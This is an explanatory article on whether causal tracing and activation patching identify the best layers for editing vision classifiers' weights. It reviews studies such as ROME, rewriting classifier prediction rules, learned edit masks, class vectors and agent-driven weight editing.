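The most serious obstacle to interpreting a site is that a researcher can't ask an image classifier different questions about the same picture, but this limit comes from classification rather than from vision. A spam filter reads text and scores every message for the same two categories, so a researcher can't ask it who sent the message or what it advertises. MAE-VQGAN works only with images, but a researcher can change its task without changing the picture.

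## Do located sites show where to edit a vision model?

Editing a network's weights can test the results of patching without a text prompt. Suppose patching suggests that an MLP in layer 8 of a classifier links stripes to "zebra". If that MLP stores the link, changing its weights should change how the classifier labels zebras and little else. Reliably locating such links would also help people choose which of a network's millions of weights to change when it makes a mistake.

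In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by its reliability, generalisation and locality. For example, a researcher might edit a classifier's weights because it labels a photograph of a zebra foal "horse". The edit is reliable if the classifier now labels that photograph "zebra". It generalises if the classifier also correctly labels other photographs of zebra foals, which the researcher didn't use for the edit. It has locality if predictions for unrelated pictures don't change. An edit that raised the "zebra" score for every picture would do well on reliability and generalisation but fail on locality.

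### The warning from language models

After tracing facts to MLPs in the early and middle layers, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME, which writes a new fact into one of those MLPs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked fact by fact whether tracing predicts where ROME works. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact they computed restoration scores across the layers, restoring five adjacent MLPs at a time. They then used ROME at one of nine layers to replace the right answer with a false one, and measured

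rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before).

The correlation between tracing scores and rewrite scores was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. The two scores should rise together if tracing shows where to edit. Edits to layers 4 to 9 could also change many facts that tracing had placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, tracing alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

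Those percentages are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits at the last layer work poorly. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving over 40% unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even when they designed the task to resemble causal tracing, so that the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, tracing added only about 3 points.

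They suggest that information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They still see some use in tracing, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, which tracing identified, than at other tokens.

Later work has mostly complicated the answer. Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion language models also worked best at the last subject token. The best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success directly. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on synthetic facts, patching identified the first MLP at the subject token. This was the best layer for ROME, but fine-tuning the last layers best preserved the model's accuracy. The best site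 therefore depends on the editing method, but a patching map does not change with the method.

Causal tracing can also locate different layers for different prompts about the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares training only a causally located band of layers with training all layers in five families of language models. The results were mixed, and a rule based on the depth at which the causal effect peaked failed on new families.

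### Carrying, storing and being convenient to edit

Carrying a signal, storing an association and being convenient to edit are three different properties of a site. A site carries a signal if information about something passes through it. It stores an association if its own weights turn one thing into another, such as stripes into "zebra". It is convenient to edit if a small change to its weights produces the desired behaviour with few side effects.

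Suppose layer A of a tiny classifier turns stripes into a zebra signal, layer B passes the signal on unchanged, and layer C adds it to the zebra logit. Restoring the output of either A or B gives a score of 1, as in any single chain. Setting B's weight to zero stops the classifier from recognising zebras, as deleting A would, even though B stores nothing about zebras.

| Claim about a site | Evidence that would support it |
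|---|---|
| It carries a signal that the prediction uses | Restoring its clean activation brings the prediction back |
| It stores an association | What it adds contains information missing from what it receives, and changing its weights alters that link |
| It is convenient to edit | Edits there are more reliable, general and local than the same edits elsewhere |

A site can also carry a signal that has little effect on the output. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in ViT-B/16 that attends to annotations on chest X-rays. Masking the annotations or painting them out confirmed that the head responds to their content. Yet removing the head had no significant effect on classification (p = 0.34), and neither did removing all three heads of this kind (p = 0.53). The effect may not be exactly zero, and other heads may compensate. Still, editing these heads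 would probably do little to stop the classifier from relying on annotations.

### Making a classifier process snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, edited convolutional networks before Meng and colleagues had published causal tracing. They think of a layer as a memory that maps a key, the vector it receives at some place in the picture, to a value, the vector it puts out there. To help a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they did the following:

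1. Take a photograph of a police van and outline the road.
2. Make a copy in which a snow texture replaces the road.
3. At one layer, record the key for the snow and the value for the original road.
4. Change the layer's weights so that the snow key now produces the road value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

For a single linear layer with weights W, snow key k and road value v, the simplest such change is

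new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Suppose the road key is (1, 0), the snow key is (0, 1), and the layer doubles the first number and triples the second. Road then produces (2, 0) and snow produces (0, 3). After the edit, both produce (2, 0). If the snow key were (1, 1), it would overlap with the road key, and the same formula would shift the road's output to (2, −1.5). Santurkar and colleagues used a method that takes the statistics of other keys into account to limit this damage.

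The single edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. The edit also had little effect on other predictions. On 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. A CLIP model labelled household objects "iPod" when someone stuck that word on them. An edit that mapped the word to a blank area corrected every such error. In a larger test on computer-altered objects, such as cars with wooden wheels, editing with three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points.

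The researchers did not use causal tracing to choose the layer. In the larger test, they tried different layers and kept whichever did best on validation images without lowering overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. Their results are good evidence that the layer was convenient to edit, and they suggest that it carried a recognisable snow signal, since otherwise no key could have singled out snow. The results don't show that the layer had stored anything about snowy roads, because the formula works just as well if the layer never linked snow to road before the edit.

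The site alone doesn't guarantee success either. One of the fine-tuning methods that failed on the snow photographs also changed only a single layer.

### Learning which weights to change

Yang and colleagues doubted that causal tracing would suit vision transformers and instead chose where to edit by testing which edits worked best. They first fine-tuned ViT-B/16 three adjacent layers at a time, changing either the attention weights or the MLPs, to correct its predictions for 100 photographs of volleyballs that it had labelled "basketball". Editing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generalisation and locality, and editing attention weights damaged locality.

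They then trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs settings for another network, to select which weights in those three MLPs to change for a given picture. For training, they pasted a piece of one photograph into another. The hypernetwork had to find a small set of weights that, when fine-tuned alone, would restore the prediction for the original photograph. This resembles causal tracing, but it restores the prediction by changing weights, so it searches directly for ones that are convenient to edit.

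To correct a real mistake, the researchers fine-tune only the marked weights on the misclassified picture and its correct label. They tested this on 2,354 photographs and 1,952 generated images in 18 groups, such as pictures with the same mistaken label or the same unusual lighting. After each edit, they measured generalisation on the rest of the group and locality on 2,071 unrelated images chosen because their predictions flip easily. Nearly every method they compared corrected the edited picture almost every time. The methods differed in how well they balanced generalisation and locality, and the learned masks did best.

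Random masks of the same size served as a control. When the edit covered less than 1.65% of the network's weights, they did much worse than learned masks. Learned masks for similar mistakes also overlapped more than those for different mistakes. The choice of weights therefore matters and depends on the mistake. But the hypernetwork selects weights for how well changing them works, so these results again show which weights are convenient to edit and give little evidence of where the network stores "volleyball".

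ROME generalised poorly in this comparison. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ROME being designed for language models, but they applied it to the last MLP rather than to layers 8 to 10, so the choice of layer may be part of the reason.

### Moving a whole class

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, edit the representation of a class instead of one mistake. They compare a network before and after fine-tuning on a task:

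class vector = average representation after fine-tuning − average representation before.

Both averages are over images of one class, at the encoder's output. To make the network forget a class, they shift its representations by −1.5 times the class vector. They can do this while the network runs, adding the shift only to pictures whose representation is similar enough to the class average. Or they can train a few weights near the end of the encoder until pictures of the class land in the shifted position. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/16, averaged over five choices of class to forget:

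| Task and classes | Before | Shift while running | Shift through weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, forgotten class | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits, other classes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| Aerial scenes, forgotten class | 99.3% | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| Aerial scenes, other classes | 96.8% | 94.6% | 90.7% |
| Textures, forgotten class | 73.5% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Textures, other classes | 82.3% | 78.1% | 72.9% |

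Shifting by a random vector of the same length left accuracy on the digit at 99.9%, so the direction matters. Kim and Do also subtracted a vector for snow, which they computed from pictures of the same kind of object with and without snow. Accuracy on snowy objects rose from 55.2% to 69.7% when they subtracted the vector as the model ran, and to 72.7% when they edited the weights instead. On objects with misleading words attached, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 88.9% and 98.9%, respectively. A simpler method that aligns pictures one by one reached 72.0% on snow and 97.7% on words. The snow test had only 140 images, so class vectors have no clear lead on snow.

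Causal tracing didn't choose this site, because a class vector is by definition located at the encoder's output. The output is an obvious place to find a class signal and a convenient place to change it, since the head computes the class scores directly from it. But when the shift is applied while the network runs, the model stops predicting the class even though every weight that helped to recognise it is intact. Żukowska and colleagues also left the weights intact when they used a circuit to suppress written labels in CLIP by changing activations.

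The version that changes weights doesn't show where the class was stored either. Kim and Do prove that, for small edits to a layer with many more weights than outputs, infinitely many weight changes produce the same shift. For example, if an output changes by w₁ + w₂, the weight changes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2) all raise it by 3. A successful edit therefore can't identify which weight was responsible for the original behaviour.

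### Where agents edit when they can choose

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, had language models edit image classifiers by inspecting activations and rewriting weights, without gradients. The tasks included moving a bird species to another class and correcting a confusion between two classes. The language models could change any weight, but GPT-6 Astra changed the final layer's weights in 291 of 292 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 296 of 308.

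This is stronger evidence of where the model is easy to edit than of where it stores information. An agent can calculate directly how a change to the final layer will affect each class score, and a single edit call could rewrite the whole layer. Even so, overall accuracy ended 3 to 4 points lower. Ease of editing also depends on training. When Ropinski and Kranz trained a vision transformer on bird photographs and simulated edits during training, Opus's average score (its success rate minus side effects) rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

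Finding the right place to edit matters much more when someone has broken a specific part of a network. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults in vision models, such as flipped filters or weights stored in the wrong order, and had an agent diagnose and repair them. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Unlike an ordinary class such as "zebra", these faults have a definite location and a known inverse. But a repair can still work somewhere other than the fault. If the fault inverts the colours before the picture reaches the network, the agent can't fix the pictures, but it can change the first layer to cancel the inversion.

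### When causal tracing chooses the layers

Among these vision editors, only *X-Edit* uses causal tracing to choose the site. For each misclassified medical image, it edits the MLPs in the three layers with the highest restoration effects. It also limits the damage to other predictions with a set of 500 correctly classified images, called anchors. If K contains what an MLP receives at the CLS token for these anchors, the method looks for a weight change Δ and a projection P such that

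(W + ΔP)K ≈ WK.

The edit can then change the output for the misclassified image while the anchors' outputs at that layer stay nearly the same.

On images of skin conditions, *X-Edit* corrected 92 of 93 errors and lowered test accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 4.0 points for ordinary fine-tuning. On one liver fibrosis task, both methods corrected all eight errors, but fine-tuning lowered test accuracy by 56.7 points and *X-Edit* by 4.3.

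These results don't show that tracing helped, because the paper doesn't compare the traced layers with any others. Protecting the anchors could account for the whole advantage over fine-tuning. The experiments did vary the number of edited layers, and editing more layers corrected more errors but reduced accuracy more. They didn't test whether the three traced layers are better than three random ones. The results support the claim that the method is convenient, and the tracing step supports the claim that these layers carry a relevant signal, but the link between the two is an assumption.

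No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared patching scores with edit success in a vision model that takes no text. The experiment would need little compute. In a 12-layer network, editing each of the 93 skin images at every layer separately would take 1,116 edits, or about 25 minutes at the 1.3 seconds per edit that *X-Edit* needed on these images, plus the time to evaluate the results. The comparison should cover generalisation and locality as well as reliability, because if edits correct the chosen image at almost every layer, as ROME did with facts in GPT-J, reliability alone can't show whether the traced layers are better places to edit.
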